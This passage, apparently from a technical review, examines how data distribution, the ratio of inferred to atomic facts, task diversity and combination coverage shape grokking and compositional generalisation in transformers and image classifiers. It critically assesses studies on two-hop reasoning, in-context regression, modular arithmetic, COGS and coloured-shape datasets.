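The trained networks behaved much like such a learner. With 50 symbols, 5,000 examples were enough to give every test combination at least one piece of supporting evidence, but the networks needed about four times as many to generalise fully. In a run with 10,000 examples, combinations with more support reached high accuracy sooner, and those with the least still lagged after long training. An average like φ doesn't capture this variation, since two training sets can have the same φ even if one spreads its examples evenly and the other leaves some facts with hardly any.

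*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also finds that overlap of this kind matters. Networks trained to apply two functions in a row had anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect accuracy on new pairs of functions, depending on whether different pairs in the training and test sets amounted to the same operation.

Johnston and colleagues tested a low ratio while keeping a high fraction of the two-hop facts in the training set. With 17 relations and 4 properties, each person has 21 atomic facts and 17 × 21 = 357 two-hop facts, a ratio of 17. With 4 relations, each person has 8 atomic facts and 32 two-hop facts, a ratio of 4. In both experiments, the training set contained all the two-hop questions except those held out for testing. Networks trained with 17 relations generalised to new questions, but those trained with 4 memorised each answer separately and never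 generalised, even though chaining facts would have let them answer far more questions with the same number of parameters.

The storage argument fits this result, since memorising takes 9 times as much storage as chaining in the first case and only 2.5 times as much in the second. But Johnston and colleagues point to the mix of questions. They always showed ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With 4 relations, this gave each two-hop answer 2.5 times as much weight in training as each atomic fact, so the networks filled up with two-hop answers before learning the facts they would need for chaining. With 17 relations, the same mix gave each two-hop answer only about 0.6 times as much weight as each atomic fact. The networks were also tiny, so a larger one might have avoided this problem.

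### Facts that appear only on their own

No ratio helped with the out-of-distribution test for composition. Wang and colleagues' network had memorised all the atomic facts in that test, but none of them had appeared in a two-hop training example. Its accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps. On the comparison task, the same kind of network did well on facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

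To find out why, the researchers traced how the network reached its answers. They replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. They also translated internal states into the words they most resembled.

In a network that had grokked composition, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the bridge entity, which the upper layers used to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already visible in the middle of the network when grokking began, but it had little influence on the answer until later in grokking. The long delay therefore seems to have occurred because the second lookup was slow to form.

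The upper layers store their own copy of the facts, but training doesn't lead them to store a fact that never serves as a second hop. When a test question requires such a fact as its second hop, it is missing from the upper layers, even though the lower layers store it. More training doesn't help, because no training example uses the fact that way. Comparison tasks avoid this problem because the network can look up both values at the same time in the same lower layers, where a fact learned on its own is already stored.

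Several studies have since tested this account by changing where facts appear or where a network stores them. The results support it on the whole:

- Johnston and colleagues held out one part of the two-hop questions at a time. Without written-out steps, their networks never generalised when a fact was missing from the position in which the test used it, even if it appeared in the other position. They could not, however, read the bridge entity more easily from networks that generalised than from those that memorised.
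- *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports an intermediate stage. After generalising in distribution, networks gradually learned to handle an isolated fact as the first hop, provided that the second hop was familiar.
- Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers of a network share their parameters with the lower four, so that one copy of the facts served both hops. Out-of-distribution accuracy then rose, though much more slowly than in-distribution accuracy.

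Venuto and Venuto changed the data without changing the network. They repeated every atomic fact with a placeholder in front, putting the fact in the position of a second hop. This added no two-hop examples, so φ remained at 12.6. On the small graph, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from near zero to 100% after a delay typical of grokking. The repetition worked only when it included the facts that the network also saw in two-hop examples. When they repeated only the isolated facts, the network didn't learn to connect them to the rule. Repeating just some of the isolated facts only partly improved accuracy on the small graph.

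This strongly supports Wang and colleagues' broader claim that the distribution of the data matters. But the ratio φ was the same in the runs that failed and the runs that succeeded, which counts against using it to summarise that distribution.

The network still failed both tests without two-hop examples. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes another addition to the data, examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of this without two-hop examples and got zero accuracy on both tests, though they note that their graph was more complex than the ones where the method had worked.

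He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether better data could replace long training. They trained a network with shared parameters on the standard graph of 40,000 facts. It fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps, but its out-of-distribution accuracy settled only after a million. They then added two-hop examples that paired the isolated facts with familiar ones, in both positions, so that the network practised the isolated facts about as much as the others. It answered the test questions correctly within 300,000 steps, using the same internal route. The test had become easier because these facts were no longer isolated, but examples in the right positions still saved most of the training.

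Long training didn't give the network a fully general rule either. When He et al. taught it 2,000 new facts, it could soon use them as first hops but not as second hops. The looped network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which reuses the same layers repeatedly, also falls short of perfect accuracy out of distribution. According to the same paper, a network trained to write out the bridge entity gets close to 100 per cent on the same kind of data.

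### Raising the ratio on questions from Wikipedia

In real collections of facts, φ is often far too low. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to raise it for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each require combining several facts from Wikipedia. It has about one inferred fact for every two atomic ones, a φ of 0.5. They used language models to write additional facts and questions:

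| Task | Original atomic and inferred facts | After augmentation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (are two places in the same country?) | 120 and 60 | 1,000 and 8,000 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Composition (who was the father of a film's director?) | 200 and 100 | 800 and 5,000 | 0.5 to 6.25 |

They chose these ratios to exceed 3.6, which they treat as the minimum for slow grokking. But 3.6 was only the lowest ratio Wang and colleagues had tried, and their networks generalised at it, so nobody had measured a minimum.

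Abramov and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type network from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. The summary of the paper gives an accuracy of up to 95 to 100 per cent. The results by task are less even:

| Test, with facts as short triplets | Original data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, in-distribution | not given | 100% |
| Comparison, out-of-distribution | 59% | 96% |
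| Composition, in-distribution | not given | 93% |
| Composition, out-of-distribution | 3% | 7% |

The headline figure therefore applies only to the comparison task. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, but a rise from 59 to 96 per cent is still large. For composition, out-of-distribution accuracy stayed very low and showed no late jump. Wang and colleagues found the same difference between the two tasks in their invented world. The cause is probably the same, since augmentation supplies more two-hop examples but doesn't put the held-out facts in the second position.

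Abramov and colleagues blame some composition errors on inconsistent answers in the dataset, which gives one person's nationality as "English" and another's as "France". This can't explain much of the failure, because in-distribution accuracy reached 93 per cent on the same kind of questions. But that figure is hard to interpret, because they first define in-distribution questions as new combinations of familiar facts, then later say these questions reuse combinations seen in training and attribute the high score to memorisation.

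Training was slower when full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the triplets, and augmentation improved out-of-distribution accuracy only modestly, even on the comparison task. The paper reports no out-of-distribution accuracy near 95 per cent for this setting. The evidence that a higher φ leads to grokking on real text is therefore weak. Augmentation worked on a narrow task about locations, with the facts already extracted from the text.

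Even there, the experiment doesn't isolate the ratio. While φ rose 16-fold, the number of inferred facts rose from 60 to 8,000 and the whole training set grew 50-fold. The paper has no control with 9,000 examples at the old ratio, which would have separated the effect of the ratio from that of size. If any two locations can form a question, the share of possible pairs in training only doubled, from about 0.8 to 1.6 per cent, which is another hint that the fraction isn't decisive. The reported scores are the best of three seeds, although the seeds differed by only one or two percentage points.

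Abramov and colleagues claim that even false synthetic facts can help, because they force the network to rely on the structure of the relations instead of on memory. This is plausible, since all the facts in Wang and colleagues' world were made up. But Abramov and colleagues didn't compare true additions with false ones, so the gain could come entirely from the true ones, or from having more examples of any kind. They acknowledge that false additions could overwrite real knowledge, which would be unacceptable in medicine or law.

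Both papers also compare their small networks with commercial models of the time. Abramov and colleagues report 87 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for o1-mini on the comparison questions. Wang and colleagues used a harder comparison task, in which the training data omits some entities' ages and the network has to infer them from comparisons with others. Their network scored 99.3 per cent, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Guessing would score 33. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because the commercial models are long obsolete and had to search thousands of unfamiliar facts in a prompt, whereas the small network had trained on them at length.

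### How high the ratio can go

Abramov and colleagues also derive a limit on φ from the shape of a collection of facts. If each entity has b atomic facts on average and the links are random, then in a large collection the number of n-hop facts per atomic fact is at most about

b^(n−1)

For two-hop questions, the maximum φ is b, because each fact ends at an entity that has b further facts. This is why Wang and colleagues' graph has a ceiling of 19. A collection with two facts per entity supports a φ of only about 2, however many questions anyone writes about it. Three-hop questions raise that limit to 4. Raising it further requires adding atomic facts that link the existing entities more densely.

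Real collections aren't random, so b is only a rough guide to φ. The exact number of two-hop facts is the sum, over all entities, of the facts leading in multiplied by the facts leading out. If half the entities each have four facts leading in and four leading out, and the other half have none, the average b is 2, but φ can reach 4. φ can also be lower than b. Many facts about people end in a year or a country, and if the collection contains no facts about that year or country, they can't be first hops.

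The limit applies only to chains. A comparison can pair any two facts about the same attribute, so 1,000 locations allow 499,500 pairs, or about 500 for each atomic fact. Sparse data is therefore mainly an obstacle for composition. A high ratio is harder to reach there, and even a high ratio is not enough for a model to compose facts that appear only on their own in training.

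## The number of different tasks: learning from context and combining skills

In the two-hop experiments, each network trained on one kind of question. When a training set mixes many tasks with different rules, a network may also learn to do a task it never trained on.

### Working out a task from its examples

In-context learning means that a trained model infers a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Given "sea: mer, sky: ciel, bread:", a language model will probably continue with "pain", although the input doesn't mention French. The model could do this by recognising one of its training tasks, or by using a general method that works for any task of the same kind. Only the general method helps with new tasks. The difference resembles that between memorising and generalising, but with whole tasks in place of single examples.

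Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the number of tasks at which a transformer changes from recalling to solving. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, and each example gave eight random inputs and a target:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The model read up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers fixed a set of M tasks for training but generated new inputs and noise for every sequence, so only the number of tasks was limited.

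The mathematics of this problem gives the best possible predictions for both approaches. A model that recalls its training tasks should average them, with each task weighted by

exp(−(the task's total squared error on the examples so far) / (2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A model prepared for any task should use ridge regression, which fits the weights directly to the examples with a slight pull towards zero.

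Suppose each task has a single weight w, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the new task is w = 0.5, and the model has seen one example, x = 2 and y = 1. The first training task predicts 2 and the second −2, so their squared errors are 1 and 9, and the recalling model gives the tasks weights proportional to e^(−2) and e^(−18). Its estimate of w is therefore almost exactly 1. Ridge regression estimates w as (2 × 1)/(2² + 0.25), or 0.47. For an input of 3, the recalling model predicts 3.0 and ridge regression predicts 1.4, while the correct answer is 1.5.

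With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the recalling model. With more tasks, it became more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the recalling model.

Raventós and colleagues located a threshold within this gradual change by keeping the tasks the same and training on more sequences from them. When the number of tasks was below the threshold, the extra training moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression and made it worse at new tasks, while above the threshold it moved the predictions closer to ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main model, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one.

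For any limited set of tasks, perfect recall gives the lowest possible training error. But above the threshold, the transformer learned a solution that had higher training error and worked for every task. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training inherently favors such solutions. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which fits this explanation, but it also made the predictions less accurate. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, while widening the main model had no effect on it.

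As the tasks got harder, the threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, from about 2^14 tasks for eight weights to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space of possibilities grows faster, at an exponential rate.

### General first, memorised later

When the small model trained on too few tasks, the timing was the reverse of grokking. Its predictions approached ridge regression early in training, then moved away as it learned its particular tasks. The step at which they turned away was roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled the number of steps before the turn. Above 1,024 tasks, there was no turn within 2 million steps. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a simplified model, where the error on new tasks rises during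 training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

Researchers disagree about whether the threshold would persist with unlimited training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) points out that Raventós and colleagues tracked only the distance to the general solution. In its own regression runs of 100,000 steps, transformers above the threshold moved closer to both the general solution and the memorising one, but the balance shifted towards memorising. The paper infers that, with enough training, transformers would probably end up memorising at every number of tasks tested. In that case, the threshold would depend on how long the model is trained.

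*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers evidence for a real boundary. It finds that the time needed to memorise the tasks grows without limit as their number approaches a certain value. A separate estimate, based on the share of tasks that the models eventually memorise, gives a consistent value. A theoretical analysis, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), also finds a sharp change as the variety of tasks grows, and its position doesn't depend on which tasks make up the test. For the amounts of training tried so far, the number of tasks predicts the outcome well. The prediction that models always end up memorising the tasks is an extrapolation from fairly short runs.

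### Modular arithmetic with a hidden rule

In modular arithmetic, the training tasks come first and the new ones later. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

The two numbers a and b define the task, so there are 29² = 841 possible tasks. The model never sees a and b. It reads up to 32 examples of x, y and z from one task and has to predict each z.

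The researchers varied the number of training tasks and the share of the 841 possible pairs (x, y) that appeared in training. Every batch held 1,024 sequences, split equally among the tasks, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each. A larger share of pairs helped the model with unfamiliar pairs, much as more cells help with a single table. Its ability to solve unfamiliar tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks. A six-layer model began to solve them when trained on 256 tasks, about 30 per cent of all those possible. With the larger moduli 37 and 47, it needed more tasks.

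Two methods can solve a new task from the examples alone. Suppose the hidden task is 6x + 6y, and in the examples (2, 3) gives 1 and (1, 5) gives 7. One method scales a single example. The pair (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so its answer is twice 1, or 2. The other method combines examples, which works for pairs like (3, 8) that aren't multiples of either one. This pair is the sum of the two examples, so its answer is 1 + 7 = 8.

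He et al. found that a two-layer model used only examples that were multiples of the new pair, while a four-layer model also learned to combine examples once it had enough of them. This explains much of the difference in the models' accuracy, because ten random examples include a multiple of a new pair only about 29 per cent of the time, whereas combining examples takes only two, unless one is a multiple of the other.

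The model developed the general method after it had learned its training tasks, and only if there were enough of them. Accuracy on the training tasks dropped as the method developed. With 256 tasks, the six-layer model's ability to solve new tasks later faded, but with 512 it lasted. He and colleagues attribute the fading to competition between memorising and generalising circuits. The smallest model went straight from memorising its training examples to solving new tasks, apparently because it had too little room to store the training tasks.

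The figure of 256 tasks is a best case, because the maps of outcomes show the best of three seeds at the best moment in training. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) repeated the design with 32 to 512 tasks and reported medians over four seeds. The models solved new tasks on familiar pairs at 256 and 512 tasks, whatever the share of pairs in training. They solved new tasks on new pairs only at the highest numbers of tasks, and success also depended on the share of pairs and on the training method.

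Qchohi and Rossi treat this change as grokking. They also measured how much the predictions differed between plausible versions of the network's parameters. This disagreement dropped sharply around the time the network began to solve new tasks, so it could be used to detect generalisation without knowing the correct answers.

The contrast with regression fits Varma and colleagues' claim that grokking requires a general circuit that is slower to learn than the memorising one. A transformer can approximate ridge regression early, before it has learned thousands of separate tasks. In modular arithmetic, it first has to learn to multiply and add with arbitrary symbols, which takes a long time. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies also differ in their networks, weight decay and measures of success.

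### Which tasks, as well as how many

In the modular experiments, the choice of tasks mattered too. He and colleagues picked tasks in sets of four, arranged as a rectangle in the table of possible values of a and b. Each value of a or b in a set occurs in two of its tasks, so learning one task gives the model half of what it needs for another. They also gave all the tasks in a batch the same sequences of x and y. Without these arrangements, the error usually stalled at about 3.0, not far below the 3.37 expected from guessing among 29 answers. The threshold of 256 therefore applies to carefully arranged tasks, and a model might learn very little from a random collection of the same size.

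For regression, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the effect of the number of tasks from that of their spread, using 480 transformers trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks whose weight vectors pointed in a narrow or wide range of directions. Models trained on few tasks failed on every kind of new task. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range solved new tasks within that range but failed outside it. Models solved tasks in nearly opposite directions only when they were trained on many tasks spread over about 120 degrees or more. Adding layers didn't change this threshold.

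### Tasks built from shared parts

When tasks share parts, a network may be able to solve a new combination of parts that it knows from other tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, tested this with invented tasks built from M modules. Each module is a table of random numbers, Θ, and a task combines up to K of them:

answer = Ω × ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …) × input)

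The strengths z₁, z₂ and so on define the task, and any module the task leaves out has a strength of zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table shared by all the tasks. The researchers trained an ordinary multilayer perceptron on some combinations of modules and tested it on the rest. The perceptron usually received a direct description of the task along with the input, unlike the models in the in-context experiments.

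Performance on held-out combinations improved as the number of training tasks grew, and larger networks did better when they had enough data. More modules or more components per task also helped, because they enlarged the family of tasks and so left more for training when the same share was held out. The researchers counted a network as successful when its R², the share of the variation in the answers it explained, passed 0.95 on held-out tasks.

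The number of training tasks needed for this grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The total grows roughly as M^K, where M is the number of modules available and K is the number combined in each task. There are 210 ways to choose four modules from 10 and 12,650 ways to choose four from 25, about 60 times as many. Redhardt and colleagues plot the measured requirement beside two reference curves: M², which rises only about sixfold between 10 and 25 modules, and 5 per cent of all tasks. They describe the requirement as sub-exponential, so the necessary share of the family should shrink as tasks gain components. But their chart covers only families with four, five and six components, which is too short a range to establish a growth law. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons.

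Scaling worked only if the training tasks covered the space of tasks in a suitable way. Redhardt and colleagues give two conditions:

- Compositional support: every module appears in at least one training task.
- Connected support: no group of modules appears only with its own members.

Suppose there are four modules, A to D, and each training task combines two of them. The tasks AB and CD meet the first condition but not the second, because no task combines a module from one pair with a module from the other. Adding BC provides that link. Without it, two different families of tasks can agree on every training task but disagree on a mixed one such as AD, so no amount of training on the same tasks can determine which family is correct.

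Experiments with 16 modules and three components per task supported both conditions, since breaking either one hurt performance on new combinations. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare noticeably lowered performance, even though every module still appeared. The conditions are therefore only a minimum, and each module must also appear often enough in training.

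With large enough networks, R² on held-out tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the task was described by a list of strengths, a sentence or a scrambled code. It was 0.97 when the network had to infer the task from a few examples, as in in-context learning.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a perceptron can approximate any such family with a number of neurons proportional to M, while memorising every task would take exponentially many. This result resembles the efficiency argument for grokking, but it shows only that a compact solution exists, not that training will find it. The experiments don't measure a delay, because the networks received newly generated inputs throughout training.

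### Word pairs or more sentences?

With natural language, it is harder to tell whether more examples or more combinations help, because a larger random sample also covers more combinations. In *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows*, Henry (2026) tried to separate the two effects on COGS, a test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. For "A cat saw the boy", the formula marks the cat as the one seeing and the boy as the one seen. The test sentences put familiar words into new roles and structures. The paper has one independent author and uses "diversity" to mean only the number of unique training examples.

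Henry measured pair coverage, the share of pairs in the test set that also appear in training. A pair might be "cat" and the role of the one who sees. Pair coverage is the language counterpart of combination coverage in images. The model was T5-small, a pre-trained language model with about 60 million parameters, and an output counted as correct only if the whole formula was right.

In the first experiment, high coverage raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. But the high-coverage set had about 4,000 unique sentences, while the low-coverage set had 200 sentences repeated 20 times. In a companion post with the same title, Henry admits that stopping there would have produced a paper called something like "Coverage Beats Scale". Later experiments held the number of unique examples equal:

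| Unique examples | Pair coverage | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 against 200 | high against 44% | 34.1% against 7.9% | +26.2 |
| 200 in both | 97% against 44% | 3.9% against 7.9% | −4.0 |
| 200 in both, random selection | 54% against 39% | 6.3% against 5.9% | +0.4 |
| 1,000 in both, random selection | 82% against 70% | 29.2% against 29.6% | −0.4 |
| 2,000 in both, random selection | 87% against 77% | 31.8% against 31.9% | −0.1 |

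The second row shows a loss because the selection program chose unusual sentences in its search for new pairs. Henry splits the original gain of 26.24 points into 30.20 from unique examples, −4.33 from unusual sentences and 0.37 from coverage itself. The first two parts are differences between successive rows of the table, and the third is the result in the third row. The parts therefore have to add up to the original gain, so the exact sum does not further confirm the split.

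High coverage is clearly not enough, since 200 sentences with 97 per cent coverage gave only 3.9 per cent accuracy. The evidence that coverage makes no difference at all is weaker. With 200 sentences, accuracy was too low to show much of an effect, and with 1,000 or 2,000, coverage differed by only 10 to 12 percentage points. Coverage below about 70 per cent remains untested at those sizes, as does deliberately adding rare pairs.

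Henry also varied how many times the model trained on each example. With 200 unique examples, accuracy was still only 1.9 per cent after 6,400 passes, so there was no sign of late generalisation from a small set. With 4,000, increasing the passes from 100 to 6,400 changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Repetition mattered at sizes between these two. With 500 examples, two of five seeds rose above near-zero accuracy after 400 passes, and all five did after 1,600. Extra passes mostly changed how many runs succeeded and had little effect on how well the successful ones did, which an average over seeds would hide.

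Four other language tests, using a network of 12 million parameters trained from scratch, gave more modest support. On three of them, more unique examples helped more than extra passes, but the gains were small. On the ReCOGS test, a revised version of COGS, the share of correct output symbols rose from 46 to 52 per cent, but the network never produced a fully correct formula. On the fourth, CFQ, that share stayed at about 11 per cent as the number of examples rose from 2,000 to 20,000. The network may have been too small for the task.

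Henry's result is therefore mainly about dataset size. It shows that new sentences help more than repeated ones, but it doesn't compare equally large datasets with more and less varied content.

### Memorised parts in new combinations

Memorising can also help a network handle new combinations. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2026), networks had to add up the handwritten digits in three pictures. Low digits were common in training and high ones rare, with 0 appearing 77,435 times across 32,000 training examples and 8 only 955 times. The researchers varied the number of 9s from about 100 to 550, then tested the networks on new pictures in which every sum included a 9.

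Three of the networks processed each picture separately and then combined the results by addition, a linear layer or a small two-layer network. They did well on the test, although most of the test combinations had never appeared in training. A fourth network processed the three pictures together from the first layer and did far worse.

A harder version added ten characters from other alphabets, each with an assigned value from 0 to 9. Each new character appeared only once in the training set, as one picture in a sum. One appearance can be enough to work out its value. For example, if a network already recognises 3 and 5, and the total of 3, 5 and an unknown character is 15, the character must be worth 7. For a linear model, Zhou and colleagues prove that this kind of subtraction recovers most rare features if few training examples contain more than one of them.

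The test sums each contained two of the ten characters, a combination that never occurred in training:

| How the network combines the pictures | Test error without weight decay | Test error with weight decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then plain addition | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

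Weight decay often speeds up grokking, but here it hurt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the networks needed to memorise the rare characters in order to combine them. This is likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Weight decay raised the average training error from about 0.001 or less to between 0.02 and 0.05 in the three networks that process pictures separately. At most ten of the roughly 32,000 examples contained a rare character, so most of that increase probably came from ordinary digits. The training error on the rare-character examples alone would better show whether the networks had memorised them.

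The fourth network fitted its training set almost perfectly without weight decay and still failed, so memorising is useful only if the network can reuse what it has stored. The three successful networks could do this because their designers made them process each picture separately. The test reused the same ten pictures of the rare characters, so it measured how well the networks handled new combinations of memorised pictures, not how well they recognised a character in new handwriting.

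## Coloured shapes and digits: more images against more combinations

Henry's larger sentence sets differed too little in pair coverage to settle whether coverage matters. Computer-generated pictures allow a much wider range of coverage, because an experimenter can draw any number of pictures of any combination of colour and shape. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) used such pictures to test whether a network can learn to recognise new combinations by training on more pictures of the same combinations, or only by training on more combinations. The question also matters for web-scale data, because most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

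The design is a grid of two properties, such as colour and shape, with n values each, giving n² combinations. Each value appears in k combinations during training, so training covers nk cells and the test uses the other n(n − k). With n = 4 and k = 2, training and testing use 8 cells each, and the combination coverage (k/n) is 50 per cent. The training cells form a diagonal band that wraps round at the edge of the grid. Images within a cell also vary in properties the network doesn't have to predict, such as position.

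| Dataset | The two properties | Values of each |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | handwritten digit and its colour | 10 |
| FunnySprites | irregular outline and its colour | 14 |
| Shapes3D | size and colour of an object | 8 |
| dSprites | size and orientation of a heart | 6 |
| PUG | animal and background | 60 |

They repeated some of the tests on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from random parameters for 100 epochs with 64 pictures per step. The network had one output for each of the two properties, and the score is the average of the two accuracies.

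### Four times as many pictures

With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was trained on six of the nine combinations and recognised nearly every new picture of those six. On the other three, its accuracy on digits fell by about 78 per cent, to below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The drop was uneven across properties, and in every dataset accuracy on at least one property fell by no more than 17 per cent.

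The score is probably below chance because the training set contains a misleading clue. Each colour in this grid appears with two of the three digits in training, and the test pairs it with the third. Learning that red pictures never show a 6 helps a network in training but makes it get every red 6 in the test wrong.

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of quantity by setting n to 3 and k to 1 and increasing the number of pictures from 7,500 to 30,000, or up to 120,000 on dSprites and FunnySprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 per cent lower than on seen ones. Training for 100 epochs takes about 47,000 steps with 30,000 pictures, compared with 12,000 for the smallest set, so lack of training doesn't explain the gap.

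But this result was almost inevitable. With k = 1, every red picture might be a 0 and every 0 red, so the network can't learn from the training set which label refers to the colour and which to the digit. Both outputs have to separate the same three groups of pictures. If they learn the same separation, at most one of the two answers can be right on an unseen combination, and the average accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent, however many pictures the training set contains.

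The repeat on MPI3D is more informative because k was 2 and each colour occurred with two shapes. More pictures of the same six combinations didn't improve accuracy on the other three. This is good evidence that adding images isn't enough by itself, though it comes from one dataset and a very small grid.

### The same number of pictures, spread more widely

The cleanest comparison holds the training set at 60,000 pictures and changes only how many combinations they show:

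| Dataset | Combinations seen | Accuracy on unseen ones, ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unseen ones, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 40 of 100 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Colored-MNIST | 80 of 100 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites | 182 of 196 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

Doubling the number of digit–colour combinations raised the ResNet's accuracy by 29 points, even though the number of pictures per combination fell from 1,500 to 750. On FunnySprites, a transformer trained on 120,000 pictures scored 57.3 per cent, lower than the one trained on 60,000. High coverage isn't always enough, since the ResNet missed a fifth of the answers on the irregular outlines even with 93 per cent of the combinations in training.

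Raising n also helped. In one series, Uselis and colleagues kept k at n − 1, so each value had one unseen partner. Coverage therefore rose with n, from 67 per cent at n = 3 to 90 per cent at n = 10, and the effect of having more values can't be separated from the effect of higher coverage. The misleading clue also weakened, because knowing the colour ruled out one digit in ten instead of one in three.

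They report that accuracy also rose with n when k stayed fixed, even though coverage falls in that case. With k = 2, going from four values to ten lowers coverage from 50 to 20 per cent, while the number of seen combinations rises from 8 to 20. Coverage is therefore not a sufficient measure of diversity, just as the training fraction was not for tables of different sizes. Within a grid of fixed size, though, higher coverage consistently gave better results.

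Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, varied pictures and combinations in the same experiment, with richer scenes. Each picture showed three to six objects, and a small transformer answered questions about it using features from a pre-trained vision model. They reserved 20 per cent of the possible objects (combinations of properties such as shape, size and material) for the test, and trained on 80, 40 or 20 per cent of them, always with 40,000 pictures. These are the results with features from DINOv2, a model pre-trained on images without labels, and the larger of their two main question-answering transformers:

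| Share of possible objects in training | Accuracy on unseen objects, CLEVRTex scenes | Accuracy on unseen objects, MOVi-C scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.4% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 70.3% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 55.4% | 54.0% |

Accuracy on familiar objects, by contrast, rose as the training set narrowed, because there were fewer combinations to learn. Testing only on familiar objects would therefore favour the narrowest set.

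A network can fail to treat colour and shape as independent even when it doesn't have to extract them from an image. Kapl and colleagues replaced the picture with a list of the objects' true properties. On CLEVRTex, the transformer then got nearly everything right after training on 80 per cent of the objects, but struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy after training on 20 per cent.

The number of pictures also mattered in their experiments. On MOVi-C, variety made little difference up to about 8,000 pictures. Beyond that, doubling the number of pictures helped more when the objects were more varied. Nearly all models did as well with about 16,000 pictures from the most varied set as with all 40,000 from the middle one.

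### Three phases of coverage

To see what coverage changes inside the network, Uselis and colleagues examined its features, the list of numbers that the final layer receives for each picture. They used three measures:

- **Decodability** is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the features with pictures of every combination, including those the network never saw. It shows whether the features contain the colour and shape at all.
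- **Linearity** is the R² obtained by approximating each picture's features as one vector for its colour plus one for its shape. A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce the features exactly.
- **Orthogonality** is the average cosine similarity between colour vectors and shape vectors. A value near 0 means that they point in unrelated directions.

The networks fell into three groups:

| | Low coverage | Moderate coverage | High coverage |
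|---|---|---|---|
| Range in the main discussion | 0–10% | 25–75% | 75–100% |
| Range in the paper's summary box | under 10% | 10–75% | over 75% |
| Decodability | under 80% | 100% | no further gain |
| Linearity and orthogonality | features entangled | begin to emerge | R² above 0.8, cosine under 0.1 (0.2 in the box) |
| Accuracy on unseen combinations | chance | 60–80% | over 90% on most datasets |

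The disagreement over where the second phase begins suggests that the boundaries are rough descriptions of gradual curves, not measured thresholds.

In the middle group, the features contain enough information to identify the colour and shape of an unseen combination, but the network still often gets them wrong. Its classifier was trained only on the seen combinations, and the features of an unseen one, such as a red triangle, may lie where that classifier assigns the wrong label. Retraining the classifier on all the combinations fixes this, but then the test no longer includes any unseen combinations.

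The low-coverage phase is less surprising. On FunnySprites, coverage is below 10 per cent only when k = 1, and on Colored-MNIST k = 1 gives exactly 10 per cent. When k = 1, each colour always appears with the same shape or digit, so the training set allows a network to confuse the two properties. Only PUG, with its 60 values, can have several combinations per value at a coverage below 10 per cent.

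Each point on the curves is a different network, trained on a different share of the grid, so these phases are also not stages that one network passes through during training. The paper reports one accuracy for each network, but not when it fitted its training set or when it generalised. Without those times the delay between the two can't be measured, so the results are evidence about coverage but not about grokking. They also don't rule out late generalisation at low coverage, since 100 passes through the data are few for a grokking experiment.

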